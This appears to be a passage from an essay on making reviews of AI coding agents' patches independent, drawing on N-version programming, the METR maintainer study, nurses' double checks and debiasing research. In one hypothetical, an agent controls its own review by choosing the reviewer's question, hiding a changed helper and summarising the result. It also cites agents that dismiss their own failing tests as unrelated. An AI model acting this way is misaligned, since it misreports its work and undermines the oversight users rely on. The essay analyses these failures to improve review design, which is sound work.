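These results seem to conflict with the finding that self-review often fails to improve a model's patch. One likely explanation is timing. A PSP programmer reviews code before running it, so the review is the first real check and many mistakes are still in the code. A coding agent has usually run its code and fixed the obvious failures before the audit starts, so fewer mistakes remain.

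PSP programmers also have a record of their past mistakes to guide the review. A project could give its agent a similar record, such as a list of boundary errors that reviewers found in the agent's earlier patches. This would provide information that a general instruction to be hostile does not contain.

### What formal independence requires

Some customers and regulators require people outside the development team to check critical systems. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification (checking whether a product meets its specified requirements) and validation (checking whether it serves its intended purpose), distinguishes three kinds of independence that such a check can have. A coding agent could have a rough equivalent of each.

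| Independence | What the standard requires | Rough equivalent for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not develop the system form their own understanding of the problem | The reviewer works out the requirements from the issue, without the agent's diagnosis |
| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and reports without needing the developers' approval | The harness starts the review, chooses its materials and sends the findings to the user unedited |
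| Financial | An organisation outside development controls the budget for the check | The reviewer has its own allowance of time and tokens, which the agent can't spend |

A fresh session provides some technical independence, because the reviewer does not see the author's reasoning. It provides less managerial independence if the author starts the session. Suppose the agent that wrote the discount patch asks a subagent in a fresh session to "confirm that 100% discounts now work", gives it only `pricing.py`, and summarises the answer for the user. The agent has chosen the question, hidden the renamed helper and controlled the report. A harness can avoid this by sending every reviewer the complete issue and diff.

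The standard's three requirements cover who does the review, who directs it and who pays for it. A review that meets all three can still repeat the author's mistake, because different people can misunderstand a problem in the same way.

### When separate programmers make the same mistakes

N-version programming relies on separate programmers making different mistakes. Several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

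In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

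The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, we would expect only about 126 such inputs. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

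In Knight and Leveson's study, more than one student made the same mistake when writing code to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. These students forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame incomplete reasoning about the geometry, not an ambiguous specification. In their preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

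The students were not generally overconfident. Those who estimated the reliability of their own programs gave figures from 75% to 100%, and most of the programs were more reliable than they expected. Programmers can evidently doubt their work and still miss the same difficult case as someone else, so making a reviewer less confident may not help it find faults.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading advocate of N-version programming, argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. He and several of his former students criticised the use of a class project, the program's small size and what they considered inadequate testing.

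In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. A later UCLA study, which its authors cited as contrary evidence, had counted identical faults but not tested whether the versions failed independently. These are different measures because unrelated faults can still cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA specification dictated so many details that the versions had little room to differ.

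The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its researchers, who included the critic John Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The original result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one class or one problem. The experiment does not rule out that a better process would reduce shared failures.

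Figures in the reply show that voting still helped. An average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while groups of three programs failed on about 40. An engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have expected the groups to fail on only about one input per million.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failures at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require. For critical aircraft systems, the limit is about one failure in a billion hours. A single system would have to run for more than 100,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

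The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in N-version programming now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Fresh sessions of one model can't exchange information, which meets Knight and Leveson's rule that their students not discuss the work with each other. But the sessions share the same training, and even models from different companies make correlated errors.

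Disagreement between versions is still useful. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system runs two programs and disconnects if their results differ too much. A harness could similarly have two sessions write a discount function separately, then compare the results. If one function accepts 0 and the other rejects it, at least one is wrong, and someone can check the issue. If both reject 0, their agreement is little reassurance, because both sessions may have misread the issue.

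### Why maintainers reject patches that pass tests

Project maintainers know much more about a codebase than an issue and its tests contain, and they have to look after the code they accept. The METR study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches covered 296 AI-written patches and 47 human ones, for 95 issues. For each rejection, the maintainers could choose one of three main reasons:

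- **Core functionality:** the patch does not correctly resolve the issue or has bugs.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the patch damages unrelated parts of the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose or ignores the project's standards, for example.

The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures came from code quality alone, and fewer of its patches failed the automated tests. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

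An adversarial self-check could catch some of the functional faults by looking for counterexamples. The quality problems are harder to catch because issues rarely state a project's standards. Reviewers like those of Shen and colleagues, which can fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a serious defect, will pass patches that a maintainer would reject as too verbose. Developers can reduce such disagreements by adding the project's standards to the requirements, but they can't write down everything an experienced maintainer would notice.

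Maintainers also judge patches inconsistently, as shown by their accepting only 68% of the human patches. However, they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the inconsistency concerned finishing touches. METR adjusts for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50%.

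The results also differed between projects. After the adjustment, the models scored lower with maintainers than with the tests by 18 percentage points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the differences may come from the reviewers rather than the projects.

Maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, which might have made them stricter or more lenient over time, but the researchers found that the order had no detectable effect. The review conditions were not fully realistic, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks and knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. They may also have recognised some of the human-written patches, which were already public.

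Because the agents could not revise their patches in response to comments, METR does not claim that they were incapable of producing acceptable code. Maintainers' comments give an agent information about what they want, which another self-review of the same patch can't supply.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the correct drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, for example by asking, "This should be 5 mg, is that right?"

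Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the patients' records to identify errors. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check when the rules required one | Doses | Share |
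|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When checks were optional, checked doses had significantly lower odds of an error (odds ratio 0.71), but nurses chose which doses to check, so other differences between the doses could explain that result. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

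The study is weak evidence against independent checks because the nurses almost never made them. It is better evidence that requiring two people to check does not ensure that they check independently.

A small randomised simulation was more favourable to double checking. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial in a simulated treatment. Among nurses who checked alone, 9% detected the wrong dose, compared with 33% of those who used a double check. For the wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. The groups were too small for a precise estimate, and the difference for the wrong dose was not statistically significant.

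Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and rated only three as good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often staff double-checked as required. It therefore remains uncertain whether double-checking prevents harm to patients.

The distinction between independent and primed checks applies to coding agents. A reviewer that is told "discounts from 0 to 100 now work" has been primed, even in a fresh session. A harness can withhold this message every time, whereas a busy nurse may find it quicker to tell a colleague the expected dose. A model can also start a new session with no memory of the first calculation, which a person can't forget at will.

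The benefit of a second calculation depends on the type of error. If one nurse misplaces a decimal point, a colleague who repeats the calculation will probably notice. But if the prescription is ambiguous, both may misread it. A second copy of a model should likewise be better at catching an occasional slip than a misreading that its training makes likely.

### Considering the opposite

People who have to check their own judgement can at least change how they do it. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for doing this. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Earlier research had found that people in this situation judge the study that supports their view to be better conducted, and often become more convinced of that view.

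The researchers told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and another to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Only the second instruction corrected the bias. In another experiment, people chose interview questions to test an impression of someone's personality. Again, prompting them to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair.

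Experts can benefit from a similar prompt. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) gave car experts a high or low suggested price for a used car, then asked them to value it. The suggestion influenced their estimates much less when the researchers also asked them for arguments against it.

After its test of a 100% discount passes, a coding agent should ask a similar question about its evidence: "If this test had failed, would I have accepted it as proof that the patch was wrong, or would I have blamed the test?" The question is meant to catch the kind of double standard Wang and colleagues found, where agents usually dismissed their own failing tests as unrelated without checking.

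Telling an agent to apply the same standard whichever way the evidence points might produce fewer false rejections than telling it to assume that its patch is wrong. The experiments with people don't establish this, because a model may follow the wording of the instruction without changing how it weighs the evidence.

The instruction also can't provide missing evidence. In the death-penalty experiment, the researchers gave people studies on both sides of the question, but an agent that has tested its patch only with the value 100 has no result for 0 to reconsider. It must first think of a case that could make the patch fail, and the audits by Mohsin and colleagues suggest that self-review often fails at this step.

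Asking people for more objections can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. People who had to list ten ways an event could have ended differently showed more of this bias than people who had to list two. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of thinking of alternatives, which makes the actual outcome seem more inevitable. Models may not react this way, but a long list of weak attacks on a patch can also make it look safer than it is.

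### Appointed critics and genuine dissent

A group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the preferred option, whatever the advocate's own opinion. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared appointed advocates with people who really disagreed. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate, varying what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Genuine dissent led people to generate more and better solutions than any of the three, even the version in which the group knew the advocate believed the position they argued for.

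In a related experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for their original view. People may dismiss an objection more easily if they know someone was assigned to raise it. These studies measured the thinking that dissent provoked, not whether a critic detected known errors, so they are only indirect evidence about code review.

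An appointed critic can still be better than none. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that devil's advocacy improved decisions compared with relying only on an expert's recommendation. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied what information groups looked for after their members had made an initial choice. Groups whose members all agreed mostly looked for information that supported that choice. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but real disagreement between members reduced it more.

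A model told to attack its own patch is an appointed critic. It can produce objections on demand, without the risk of offending a colleague. But its objections don't come from a different experience of the project. It also loses nothing by dropping a valid objection, which the critic did in Qiu and Gill's case of false consensus.

People who disagree often know something the others don't. A payments specialist might object to the discount patch because the shop records full-price orders as having a 0% discount. Telling a model to act as a payments specialist doesn't give it those records. A developer can supply some of the missing knowledge by giving the reviewer order data, past bug reports or the project's rules. The developer can also let it run the code to show that an objection is real.
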